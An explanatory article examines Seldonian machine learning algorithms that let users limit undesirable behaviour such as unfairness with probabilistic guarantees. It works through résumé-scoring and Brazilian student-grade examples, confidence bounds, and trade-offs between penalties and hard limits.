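# Can people without technical expertise safely steer machine learning by naming bad outcomes?

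## What the user decides and what the algorithm must prove

In machine learning, a computer fits a rule, called a model, to data instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote by hand. Models now influence who gets a loan or a job, how long people spend in prison and which treatment a patient receives in intensive care. The people who use them may know lending, law or medicine very well but very little statistics. *AI Safety*, a UMass Amherst web page for general readers, argues that it is unreasonable to expect these people to keep the models well behaved.

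*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the designer, a machine learning expert who builds a learning method, from the user, who applies it to a problem. It defines users broadly, to include a child with a LEGO robot kit, a businessperson fitting a line to points in Excel, a scientist with a table of measurements and a machine learning researcher working on a self-driving car. The paper proposes that users should only have to define which behaviour is unacceptable, and that designers should build methods that take care of the rest. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, in *Science* in 2019.

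### The ordinary recipe

Most learning methods share one recipe. Someone fixes a set Θ of allowed models and an objective f, a function that gives every model θ a score. The method then looks for

θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), with θ in Θ,

that is, for an allowed model whose score no other allowed model exceeds. If the task is to predict a number, Θ might hold all straight lines and f might be the mean squared error with a minus sign in front, so that the best score goes to the line with the smallest squared misses on average. If the task is to sort cases into classes, f might be the share of cases that the model sorts correctly.

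The same recipe applies to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The model is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. One run of a policy (a day of treatment, say) produces a history of situations, actions and rewards, where a reward is a number that scores how well that step went. The return summarizes the whole history as a single number, and f is typically the policy's average return.

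In all these cases, no one can observe f directly, because the score that matters depends on future applicants and future days. The method can only estimate it from the available data.

A user who wants to rule something out has to work through Θ or f, and both are hard to use for this. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a robot controlled by a neural network never to harm a human. Through Θ, the user would have to exclude every network that leads to harm, but the user typically cannot tell which networks those are. Through f, the user would subtract a penalty for harm, but its weight relative to the rest of the objective is hard to set without further data analysis. The penalty also only lowers a harmful network's score, so with limited data the search may miss the best network and return a harmful one.

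Chance-constrained programming, an optimisation method that Charnes and Cooper introduced in 1959, comes closer to what the user wants. It lets the user set a small maximum probability that a solution will exceed a limit. In its usual form, though, the user must already know the probability distribution of the uncertain quantities, and people usually turn to learning from data because they don't know it.

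### A constraint on the method

The 2017 and 2019 papers move the demand from the model to the method that produces it. The demand is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the formula, D is the entire training data set. It is treated as random because a different sample of applicants or patients would have given different data. The learning algorithm is a, and a(D) is the model it produces from D. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and any value above zero is unacceptable. In practice, g is often a measured quantity minus a tolerance ε. For example, a user who can accept a gap of 0.1 between two groups' average prediction errors sets g to the gap minus 0.1. The user also chooses δ, the failure probability, which is the largest acceptable chance that the algorithm returns a model with g above zero. The whole formula is a behavioural constraint, and a user may impose several, each with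 its own g and δ.

The designer's task then takes the form that Thomas and colleagues named a Seldonian optimisation problem:

arg max f(a), with a in A, such that Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every constraint i.

This resembles the ordinary recipe, but the search now runs over a set A of algorithms, and f scores algorithms. Finding the best algorithm is generally intractable, so an algorithm is called Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints and is designed to do well on f, even if it isn't the best. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. As Thomas explained in a 2019 UMass Amherst press release, *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics demand certainty that no human will come to harm, and robots that can never have such certainty end up paralysed. Seldon avoids this problem by reasoning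 about safety in probabilities.

The 1 − δ guarantee has to apply to whatever the whole procedure finally returns, because requirements on individual models are not enough. Thomas and colleagues consider requiring that the chosen model be safe with probability 1 − δ, but reject this because a particular model either is safe or is not, and no probability attaches to it. Another option is to admit every model that the data support as safe with confidence 1 − δ, then pick the one with the best score. This also fails, because each unsafe model has a small chance of looking safe by luck, and with many models, some are likely to. The probability of ending up with an unsafe model can be as large as δ times the number of models (or 1, if that product exceeds 1), so with δ at 5%, twenty models are enough to make the guarantee empty.

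Because the constraint applies to the algorithm, the designer has to meet it before any user appears. This shifts the burden from user to designer, and makes it heavier than the ordinary one. The designer cannot know which harm a later user will name, so they must choose a class of possible g's and build an interface that lets users pick one without knowing the value of g for any model.

For reinforcement learning the interface can be very simple. The user looks at histories and marks each one −1 if something unacceptable happened in it and 0 if not. Call this mark r′(H), for a history H, and let θ₀ be the policy now in use. The algorithm then works with

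g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ],

where E stands for the average over the histories that a policy produces. If the present policy leads to a bad day 4 times in 100 and the new one 3 times in 100, g is −0.04 + 0.03 = −0.01, and the new policy is acceptable. The user has only had to recognise a bad day, such as one with dangerously low blood sugar. It should be noted that this g compares the new policy with the old one. A poor starting policy sets a low bar.

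### From data to a model, or to none

The regression and classification algorithms in the 2019 paper share a design that is simple enough to follow by hand.

1. The algorithm splits the data in two. In the regression version, 20% of the records go into a part D₁ and 80% into a part D₂.
2. From D₁ it selects one candidate. It estimates each model's score, and it also predicts from D₁ whether the model would pass the coming test on D₂. The candidate is the model with the best estimated score among those it predicts will pass. The prediction errs on the cautious side (one version doubles the margin of error at this stage), because a candidate that only just seems safe on D₁ will often fail on D₂.
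3. It runs the safety test on D₂. It computes the candidate's average undesirable behaviour in those records, adds a margin for bad luck, and so obtains a high-confidence upper limit on g.
4. If the upper limit is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

The margin in step 3 can come from Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 theorem about averages of independent bounded quantities. For m test records whose values span a range b, the margin is b·√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). Suppose that each record shows harm or no harm, that the user tolerates harm in 10% of cases, and that δ is 5%. With 10,000 records, 8,000 go to the test and the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so a candidate passes if it does harm in no more than about 8.6% of the test records. With 125 records, 100 go to the test and the margin is 12.2 points, which is more than the tolerance, so the algorithm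 has to refuse even a candidate that did no harm in the test.

The guarantee depends entirely on the safety test. A poor choice in step 2 reduces accuracy or leads to a refusal, but it does not make the method unsafe. Using D₂ in the selection step would make it unsafe, because a candidate picked partly for looking harmless on certain records will look more harmless on them than it really is. The split is unnecessary when there are only a few alternatives. The reinforcement learning algorithm in the same paper tests every alternative on a short list using the same data, with δ divided among the tests, and selects the one with the best estimated return among those that pass.

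The framework treats No Solution Found as acceptable by setting g to zero or below for this answer, because most applications already have a way of making decisions, such as a physician's dosing rule or an older model, that can stay in use. Thomas and colleagues concede that the approach may not be viable where no such method exists and a decision must be made.

A refusal can have two causes. There may be too little data for the confidence the user wants, or the user may have asked for the impossible, such as two definitions of fairness that no single model can meet together. In the first case the user should collect more data, and in the second they have to give up one of the demands. The refusal alone does not show which case applies, and the 2019 paper listed explaining refusals among the open problems. For a user without statistical training, this gap seems more serious than its place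 in a list of future work suggests.

An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns No Solution Found satisfies every behavioural constraint, for any g and any δ. It therefore meets the definition of a Seldonian algorithm, but it is useless. The authors acknowledge this and reply that a sensible f would give such an algorithm a very low score. That is fair, but it means that calling an algorithm Seldonian does not tell us whether it is useful. We also have to ask how often a method returns a model, how much data it needed, and how good the model is.

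### What the failure probability counts

The constraint means that if the algorithm were run on many training sets, each drawn afresh from the same source, at most a share δ of the runs would produce a model that breaks the limit. This is different from the chance of harm each time someone uses a model. Once a model exists, whether it breaks the limit is fixed.

Thomas and colleagues use a tumour classifier to distinguish the tolerance from δ. The user might call a classifier acceptable if its probability of declaring a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1%. This tolerance is part of g. If δ is 5%, then at least 95 in 100 training sets should lead either to a classifier that meets the 0.1% limit or to a refusal. Patients still face a risk of up to 0.1% when the classifier is acceptable. If the training set is one of those that produce an unacceptable classifier, every patient it is used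 on faces a higher risk, and the constraint doesn't limit how much higher.

Because refusals count as successes, the constraint can hold even when a large share of the returned models are bad, which a lay user is unlikely to guess. Suppose that on 100 training sets the algorithm refuses 90 times, returns a sound model 5 times and returns a bad one 5 times. The constraint holds at δ = 5%, although half of the returned models are bad. A good algorithm will not behave this way, but the formula permits it. The more often an algorithm refuses, the less tightly δ limits the share of bad models among those it returns.

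The guarantee covers one run. If the user retrains k times, the chance that at least one run yields a bad model can be as high as kδ. With monthly retraining for a year at δ = 5%, that chance could reach 60%. The chances of violating separate constraints add up the same way unless the user combines the constraints into a single g.

### Exact and approximate guarantees

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of bounded values, but its margins are wide because it is so general. Student's t-test, a standard tool for judging averages from samples, gives much narrower margins but assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For large samples, this assumption is roughly true but hardly ever exactly true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it has the same design as a Seldonian algorithm but relies on reasonable assumptions like this one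 that are not strictly correct.

In a synthetic hiring problem, with ε at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a model more often than not. The version with the t-test needed around 10,000, and its rate of violations in the experiment still stayed below 5%. The authors regard the approximate kind as a good middle ground and note that medical research relies on the same approximations every day. They also warn that users may have no idea what an algorithm assumes. They ask designers to state the assumptions openly, and not to relabel a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by declaring it valid only for problems that satisfy its assumptions.

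How much the assumption matters depends on the harm. If 100 test records each show whether harm occurred, and none shows harm, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 12.2% on the rate of harm. The t-test computes its margin from the spread of the values, and 100 identical zeros have no spread, so its upper limit is 0%. The first limit is far too pessimistic, and the second is unjustified because 100 records without harm don't prove that harm never happens. The t-test is most likely to fail this way when the harm is rare, and many of the harms people care about most are rare.

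For a record without failures there is an exact answer, and it is simple enough for anyone to use. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. That limit is 3.0% for the 100 clean records, almost 14% for 20 clean trials, and 1.5% for 200. Supporting the claim that the rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a failure.

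The rule is useful for checking experimental reports that an algorithm "never" misbehaved, as long as the reader knows what counted as a trial. In tests of Seldonian algorithms, a trial is usually a complete run of learning on a new data set, so n is the number of runs, not the number of patients or students in them. The trials must also resemble the conditions of real use, because a clean record in a simulator gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for that simulator.

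### What the user still has to supply

The framework addresses only the case in which the user knows what must not happen but has no workable way to tell the algorithm. The researchers say explicitly that it does not give machines a sense of morality or human-like values, and that it does not prevent harms the user never considered. On UMass Amherst's web page, they aptly describe the aim as obedience, and an obedient method is only as good as the instruction it receives. The researchers describe the published algorithms as only a proof of principle.

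Whether a person without technical expertise can steer such a method therefore depends partly on whether they can recognise the harm and express it, and a proof about the algorithm settles neither. Marking histories as good or bad works only if the harm shows in the history and the person marking it notices. The interface determines how the user turns a bad outcome they can point to into a function g. It may require them to mark a record or to write an equation in terms of false negative rates, which are very different tasks for a physician or an admissions officer. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues still listed definitions in ordinary language as future research.

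The guarantee may not cover what the user meant. A user who asks that a new insulin policy never cause dangerously low blood sugar may receive a proof only that it will probably not do so more often, on average, than the old policy did, as long as future days resemble those in the data.

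## Why ordinary settings call for statistical knowledge: scoring résumés

A problem in the supplement to the 2019 *Science* paper, small enough to solve by hand, shows what an ordinary learning method requires of its user. A company wants to predict job applicants' aptitude from a single résumé score, so that a human reads only some of the applications. It has records of 1,000 past applicants, each with a résumé score x, a measure y of how able the person turned out to be, and the person's group, A or B. New résumés do not state the group. Both x and y range roughly from −3 to 3.

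Thomas and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they know things about the applicants that the company cannot. Half the applicants are in group A and half are in group B. In each group, aptitude follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for group A and −1 for group B. Each résumé score is the applicant's aptitude plus random noise, drawn from the same distribution for both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The gap in aptitude is an assumption of the example, not a claim about real groups.

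The company fits a straight line by least squares, which means that it picks the line with the smallest mean squared error. To measure unfairness, Thomas and colleagues define a discrimination statistic,

d = E[ŷ − Y | A] − E[ŷ − Y | B],

where ŷ is the predicted aptitude and Y the true one. The first term is the average over-prediction for group A, and the second is the same for group B. If d is zero, the line errs by the same amount on average in both groups. A negative d means that it favours B. Higher predictions for one group do not count as discrimination here, because that group may really have higher aptitudes.

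Over 10,000 simulated training sets, d averaged −0.67. The line typically rated members of A a third of a point too low and members of B a third of a point too high.

### Looking for the cause

A user who noticed this gap would naturally look for a mistake, but neither unequal group sizes nor biased records can explain it. A method trained on few members of a group may fit them badly, but the two groups here are the same size. The records are unbiased because past and future applicants come from the same population and the recorded aptitudes are accurate.

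Too little data is not the cause either, because with unlimited data, least squares would converge to the line ŷ = 2x/3, for which d is still −0.67.

The line 2x/3 is the best straight-line predictor, but the best predictor overall is the curve (x + tanh(x/2))/2, where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The supplement states that 2x/3 is the best predictor of any shape because its derivation mistakenly merges two bell curves into one. Correcting this doesn't change the conclusion, because the curve lowers the squared error only from 0.667 to about 0.662 and still has a d of about −0.65.

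The line discriminates even though it never uses the group label, which many people would expect to make it fair. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, explains that leaving gender or ethnicity off résumés is not enough because other features, such as where someone lives, can carry the same information. In the example, the résumé score itself differs between the groups.

Giving the method the group label would help here. If the company fitted a separate line for each group, it would get (x + 1)/2 for A and (x − 1)/2 for B. Then d would be zero and the squared error would fall to 0.5, so the predictions would be fairer by this measure and more accurate. Thomas and colleagues list three conditions for this remedy. The company must know each new applicant's group. It must have enough data (in a different population, with five people per group, separate lines gave an average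 d of 0.42). And over- and under-predictions must count in proportion to their size, which a user may not want. Separate lines also give a member of B a prediction one point lower than a member of A with the same résumé score, which many employers could not defend.

The actual cause is a noisy résumé score combined with the goal of minimising squared error. A very good résumé is partly due to luck, so the guess with the lowest expected error lies closer to the average of all applicants, which is zero. This lowers predictions for high-aptitude people, who are more common in group A, and raises them for low-aptitude people, who are more common in group B. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) examines this mechanism in general and finds that noise still affects the gaps between groups even with infinite data.

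So nobody made a mistake that the company could find and fix, because the method optimized the objective it was given. Recognizing this takes some statistical training, even when the model is a straight line with one input. This supports the argument that users should not have to diagnose such failures themselves.

### What a smaller gap costs

Suppose the company keeps a single line and changes its slope. Write the prediction as ax. (Moving the whole line up or down shifts both groups' errors equally, so it leaves d alone and only adds to the squared error.)

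The average résumé score in group A is 1, so the average prediction is a, while the average aptitude is 1. The average over-prediction is therefore a − 1. In group B it is −a + 1. Subtracting gives

d = 2a − 2.

For the squared error, we need three averages over all applicants. The average of Y² is 2, because the group means contribute 1 and the spread around them contributes another 1. The noise adds 1 to this for X², which makes 3. The noise is unrelated to aptitude, so the average of X times Y stays at 2. Expanding the square gives

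E[(aX − Y)²] = 3a² − 4a + 2.

This is smallest at a = 2/3. The table shows what happens as the slope rises from there. Its last column is for the penalty method, discussed next.

| Slope a | Discrimination statistic d | Mean squared error | Penalty weight λ that leads there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
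| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 or more |

Reducing the gap to 0.1 raises the squared error by about 36%, and eliminating the gap raises it by 50%. At a slope of 1, the company takes each résumé at face value, and the only remaining error is the noise.

Much of this extra error comes from not using the group label, since separate lines had an error of 0.5 with no gap. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) reports a similar pattern in simulations of classification. As the permitted unfairness shrank, the extra error grew sharply for methods without the label but stayed relatively stable for methods with it. A user who sets a tight limit on unfairness and also forbids use of the label should expect a larger error.

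### Choosing a weight or choosing a limit

The ordinary way to reduce the gap is a soft constraint, which is a penalty inside the objective. The company would minimise

mean squared error + λ|d|,

where the penalty weight λ sets how heavily unfairness counts against accuracy. For this example the solution is a = (2 + λ)/3 until λ reaches 1, after which the slope stays at 1. A company that wants |d| to be at most 0.1 needs a λ of at least 0.85.

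We had to know the population to calculate that number. The supplement reports a different value, about 4.9, which does not follow from its stated formula. We would not put much weight on the discrepancy, but neither number looks obviously wrong, and a user could not tell which was right.

The correct λ also changes with facts the user does not know. If the noise in the résumé scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the company would need a λ of 3.7 for the same gap of 0.1. If it kept λ at 0.85, the gap would be 1.05, more than ten times what it wanted. If the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.5, a λ of about 0.14 would be enough.

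In the Seldonian version, the user instead sets the tolerance ε, and the algorithm has to find a slope for which |d| ≤ ε. Thomas and colleagues call the difference between the two parameters "subtle but important". The tolerance is in the units of the prediction errors, so a hiring manager who knows what a point of aptitude means can judge whether a gap of a tenth of a point is acceptable. The meaning of that limit does not change when résumés become noisier.

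Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning, where models are large neural networks. They argue that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own, its effect is hard to predict, and a value that works on one task may fail on another. Users therefore have to try different weights, with a full training run for each. In one example, a systematic search took seven runs to find a weight that set at least half of a network's parameters to zero. They also give a small problem in which no weight works, because every choice either breaks the limit or is much stricter than the limit requires, which makes the result on the main objective much worse. The résumé problem is easier, since every gap between 0.67 and 0 has a weight that produces it.

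Their point about accountability seems just as important to us. People can see and question a decision to raise a limit from 0.1 to 0.3, whereas lowering λ can have the same effect but be mistaken for routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues would use a penalty rather than a constraint for a mere preference, or for a quantity with no clear threshold. They also concede that a model that satisfies a constraint in training can violate it on new data, although penalties have the same weakness. In the résumé example, suppose that the company penalises d so heavily that the gap in its 1,000 records is exactly zero. By a rough calculation, the true gap would still exceed 0.1 about 11% of the time, or about 60% of the time with only 100 records.

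The remedy therefore requires both replacing λ with ε and running the safety test on held-out data, and the test needs far more records. In this hiring problem, even the t-test version needed around 10,000 applicants, so a company with 1,000 would usually receive No Solution Found.

The two approaches can also be combined. Thomas and colleagues built a version of their algorithm that penalises d in the objective and then applies the safety test. The penalty can bring the gap below the limit, and the guarantee holds even if λ is poorly chosen, because the safety test still comes last.

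### What the other remedies ask the user to know

A hard constraint removes unacceptable models from the search in advance. In the example, it allows only slopes between 0.95 and 1.05. We could set those limits only because we knew the average résumé score and the average aptitude in each group. The company has only estimates of these from a sample. If it treats the estimates as exact, it may again accept a model whose gap looks acceptable in the records but is actually too large. Hard constraints work well when the user knows the system in detail, as engineers sometimes do when they must keep a machine out of certain dangerous states.

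To use chance constraints in their usual form, the company would need to know the joint distribution of résumé scores, aptitudes and groups. If it knew that, it would hardly need to learn from data. One variant requires only a set of possible distributions that includes the true one, and another requires only a way to generate fresh samples. Thomas and colleagues argue that these variants tend to restrict the form of the problem too heavily, and they knew of none that could handle the résumé example.

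Robust optimisation looks for a model that performs reasonably well across a range of environments. The user has to supply that range. For example, the company might say that the noise lies between 0.5 and 2 and that the groups differ by no more than 3 points. If the range is too narrow, it may exclude the true values. If it is too wide, the method has to guard against so many possibilities that it predicts poorly.

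Risk-sensitive methods require less knowledge from the user. They penalise results that vary a lot, or they concentrate on the worst outcomes. But the user has little control over what counts as bad. A method that guards against very large prediction errors may still allow a modest error that always favours the same group.

Multiobjective methods don't require a weight at the start. They compute all the models that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. In the example, these are the lines with slopes from 2/3 to 1, and the user still has to pick one. This may work well if the user can see the table above, but the company has only an estimate of it.

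The Seldonian version requires the company to know each past applicant's group and how able that applicant turned out to be. It will not know the group of new applicants. A real employer usually learns how able applicants are only for the people it hired. The version based on Hoeffding's inequality also needs an upper bound on the size of a prediction error. Bell curves have no such bound, so even in this simplified example someone would have to choose a figure and accept that it is not strictly true.

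### The user still has to choose d

A sceptic could reply that this moves the difficulty from λ to d. The user no longer has to know how heavily to penalise unfairness but must still define it, and a hiring manager seems unlikely to write down the formula for d.

The résumé example strongly supports this reply. If two applicants, one from each group, have the same true aptitude, their résumé scores follow the same distribution, so any single line gives them the same prediction on average. The least-squares line is therefore perfectly fair if fairness means treating equally able people equally, even though it discriminates against group A under d.

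The separate lines, by contrast, bring d to zero, but at any given aptitude they rate members of B a point lower on average than members of A. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes the same effect in lending, where uncertainty in the predictions pulls each group's scores toward that group's average, so people with the same ability to repay can face different chances of approval.

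A third definition requires equal average predictions in the two groups. The company could satisfy it by predicting zero for everyone, but d would be −2, three times as bad as under least squares. In this population the gap in average predictions always equals d + 2, so no predictor can bring both gaps close to zero. A user who demands both should receive a refusal, with no help in deciding which demand to drop.

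Thomas and colleagues say that d is only an illustration and does not capture every kind of discrimination. Their full formula also lets the user weight large and small errors differently, so there is one more decision to make. They defend their approach by arguing that the user only has to say which quantity to limit. This does reduce what the user has to know, because the company can skip the search for causes described above and never has to learn that the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

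Choosing the quantity still takes some understanding of what the alternatives imply. Seldonian ML, a UMass Amherst website about these algorithms, describes an interface that makes it easy for "data scientists" to select a definition of safety or fairness. Data scientists are a much narrower group than the intended users described in the 2017 paper.

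## Predicting students' grades under a limit on unfairness

Thomas and colleagues made up the applicants in the résumé problem, so it could not show whether ordinary methods produce such gaps on real records. To find out, they used data on 43,303 students in Brazil. The data include each student's nine entrance exam scores, gender and average grade over the first three semesters at university, on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A). The task is to predict the grade from the exam scores. UMass Amherst notes that a university could use such predictions to filter applications.

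The measure of unfairness was again the discrimination statistic d, here the average over-prediction for women minus the average over-prediction for men. The tolerance ε was 0.05 grade points, and the failure probability δ was 5%.

| Method | Discrimination statistic d |
|---|---|
| Least-squares regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Regression with penalty weight λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
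| Regression with penalty weight λ = 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with λ = 1.0 | 0.01 |

All three ordinary methods predicted grades that were too low for women relative to men. Replacing the linear model with a neural network or a random forest made almost no difference, so a user could not have avoided the problem by picking a more flexible method. Thomas and colleagues consider the gap large because most grades lie close together near the top of the scale.

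A penalty weight of 0.1 left the gap almost unchanged, and a weight of 1.0 nearly closed it. In the quasi-Seldonian versions, d stayed within the limit at all three weights.

These figures are weak evidence about the failure probability, though. Thomas and colleagues predicted each student's grade with a model trained on all the other students, which took 43,303 training runs, and the quasi-Seldonian versions returned a model every time. The runs show that a model with a small gap exists and that the algorithm can find it. But they test the 5% failure probability little better than a single trial would, because any two of the training sets have all but one of their students in common. Thomas and colleagues also used the error bars from these runs to claim that a penalty weight of 1.0 would break the limit more than 5% of the time, and that claim has the same weakness.

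### How the gap closes

For a linear model, d is the gap between women's and men's average predictions minus the gap between their average grades. The grades are fixed, so the algorithm can change d only by changing the predictions. Because gender is not an input, a man and a woman with identical scores still receive identical predictions, and the algorithm has to shift weight towards exams on which women do comparatively well.

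The user did not have to know any of this, or which exams those were. We think this is the experiment's best evidence for the framework's proposed division of labour.

Having nine exam scores probably also explains why the limit reduced accuracy so little. With one résumé score, the company could change only one slope, and removing the gap raised the squared error by 50%. Nine scores allow many weightings that predict almost equally well, and some of these leave a much smaller gap than others. Thomas and colleagues report only a slightly higher squared error for the quasi-Seldonian versions, and they correct the common misreading that these fairer models predicted better for everyone.

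### The price of making no assumptions

The safety test pairs women with men in the held-out data, leaving out any surplus members of the larger group. For pair i, Zᵢ is the woman's prediction error minus the man's, and the average of these differences estimates d. Because the limit applies to |d|, the test must rule out a gap above the limit in either direction, and it allots half of δ, or 2.5%, to each.

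With m pairs, the version that uses Hoeffding's inequality computes the upper limit

Z̄ + b·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

where Z̄ is the average of the Zs and b is the width of the range in which they can possibly lie. The version with Student's t-test computes

Z̄ + t·s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the Zs in the data and t is a number from a standard table, about 1.96 here for large samples. Each version repeats the calculation with the signs of the Zs reversed and takes the larger result.

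Suppose that predictions, like grades, always lie between 0 and 4. One error then lies between −4 and 4, and the difference of two errors lies between −8 and 8, so b is 16. For a margin of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality needs

m = 16² × 3.69 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 189,000 pairs.

If the standard deviation of the Zs is 1, the t-test needs (1.96/0.05)², or about 1,500 pairs. These numbers are minimums, because a margin of 0.05 equals the whole tolerance and a model would pass only if its measured gap were exactly zero.

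The Brazilian data include too few students to form 189,000 pairs. If 80% of the students go into the safety test and half of them are women, there are about 17,300 pairs, and Hoeffding's margin is 0.165. With a margin that wide, the algorithm would have rejected every model, including a perfectly fair one. This is presumably why Thomas and colleagues ran only the t-test versions on this problem.

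Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for a population in which half of the pairs differ by +8 and the other half by −8, though real grades are nothing like this. The t-test's weakness with rare harms hardly matters here, because every student contributes an error of ordinary size.

A user could instead choose a bound by Maurer and Pontil, which Thomas and colleagues mention. It uses the measured spread as well as the range and holds for any distribution of bounded values. By our calculation, it would need about 8,800 pairs for the same margin, and its margin on the Brazilian data would be about 0.03. If the standard deviation really is close to 1, a fully Seldonian version was therefore feasible. Most of the extra data required in this example is due to a crude inequality, and much less of it to avoiding the assumption of a bell curve.

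### Typing a definition of unfairness

An admissions office may care less about the exact grade than about a yes-or-no judgement. In a further set of experiments, the algorithm had to predict whether a student would average at least 3.0, and the user could define unfairness by typing an expression. The building blocks are rates, such as the false negative rate (the share of students who did reach 3.0 but whom the classifier expected to fall short), together with ordinary arithmetic. UMass Amherst gives this example:

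| FN[male] − FN[female] | ≤ 0.1.

Thomas and colleagues tested five definitions of fairness from the research literature, one at a time. One of them allows the false negative rates of men and women to differ by at most ten percentage points.

| Definition | What it compares between men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Gap of at most 0.15 |
| Disparate impact | The same two shares, as a ratio | Smaller share at least 0.8 of the larger |
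| Equal opportunity | False negative rates | Gap of at most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates | Gap of at most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | False negative and false positive rates | The two gaps add up to at most 0.35 |

These limits are illustrative, and most are loose. For example, a limit of 0.2 on the gap in false negative rates would allow a classifier to overlook 10% of capable men and 30% of capable women.

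The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate in a typed expression, then combines the intervals into one for the whole expression. The regression problem's method of averaging over pairs doesn't work here because some expressions, such as ratios, have no unbiased estimate.

As a result, two definitions that look like restatements of each other can need very different amounts of data, and a user could not tell this from the expressions they type. Suppose that in the test data a classifier predicts success for 50% of the men and 44% of the women. With 1,400 students of each gender, Hoeffding's inequality gives each share an uncertainty of about four percentage points, if the algorithm divides δ evenly among the four limits it needs. The true shares could then be as far apart as 54% and 40%, a gap of 0.14, so the classifier passes the test for demographic parity. But the ratio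 could be as low as 40/54, or 0.74, so it fails the test for disparate impact, even though the measured ratio of 0.88 would pass comfortably. To pass, the user would need about 4,400 students of each gender, roughly three times as many.

### Accuracy, refusals and violations

For each definition and each size of training set, Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials. In each trial they drew a training set from the student data and tested the resulting classifier on a larger set of other students. They recorded the classifiers' accuracy, how often each method returned a classifier, and how often it broke the limit.

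The researchers compared their algorithms with several standard classifiers that ignore fairness and two methods designed to improve it. Fairlearn, a Microsoft library, accepts a tolerance much like ε. Fairness Constraints, a method by Zafar and colleagues, limits the covariance between gender and the classifier's output. This covariance has no simple relation to the ratio in disparate impact, so a user cannot work out which setting corresponds to a ratio of 0.8. The researchers tried both methods at settings of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, except where Fairlearn could enforce the definition directly.

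The standard classifiers usually broke the limits at every data size. The two fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke them for at least some definitions of fairness. The comparison is somewhat harsh on them, because Fairlearn then supported only demographic parity and equalized odds, and Fairness Constraints aimed only at disparate impact. But on small training sets, both also returned classifiers that were unfair by the definitions they were meant to enforce. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept their failure rates below 5% throughout.

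These trials are much better evidence than the regression experiment, because the training sets really differ. If 250 independent runs produce no violation, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1.2%. But these runs are not fully independent, because they all draw on the same 43,303 students, and the largest training sets overlap the most.

On small training sets, however, the Seldonian algorithms avoided unfair classifiers in large part because they often returned No Solution Found instead of a classifier. The classifiers they did return were sometimes less accurate. With enough data, they consistently returned a classifier about as accurate as the best alternatives, which were often unfair. An admissions office with data on thousands of past students would therefore probably lose little accuracy by using these algorithms, but an office with data on only a few hundred would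 usually get no classifier.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* later repeated the experiment with Fairlearn 0.7.0 in place of 0.2.0 and a looser limit of 0.2 for demographic parity. The newer Fairlearn reached nearly the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data, which the old one never did. It still broke the limits, and it broke the one on disparate impact with high probability at most data sizes. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data and was the only method that never broke a limit. But with 50 trials per data size, having no failures only shows that the failure rate is below 5.8%, which falls just short of supporting the promised 5%.

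### Demands that conflict

Contradictory demands, like those in the résumé problem, should lead to a refusal. But a user who imposes all five definitions in the table with very tight limits may instead receive a useless classifier, because one that predicts success for every student satisfies all five. With such a classifier, both groups have the same share of positive predictions, no false negatives and a false positive rate of 100%.

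Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men reach 3.0, and that a classifier has the same error rates for both. The gap in positive predictions is then

0.2 × (TPR − FPR),

where TPR is the share of successful students whom the classifier identifies and FPR is the false positive rate. A limit of 0.15 on this gap allows TPR and FPR to differ by 0.75, which leaves room for a good classifier. A limit of 0.02 allows a difference of only 0.1. The classifier might predict success for 55% of the students who will succeed and for 45% of those who won't, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. It would still pass every test of fairness, so the user has to look at its accuracy too.

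The algorithm should give a real refusal if the user also demands that predictions of success, and predictions of failure, come true equally often for men and for women. When success rates differ between groups, only a classifier that is always right or always wrong can meet this demand and also have equal error rates, and nobody can predict grades perfectly from nine exam scores.

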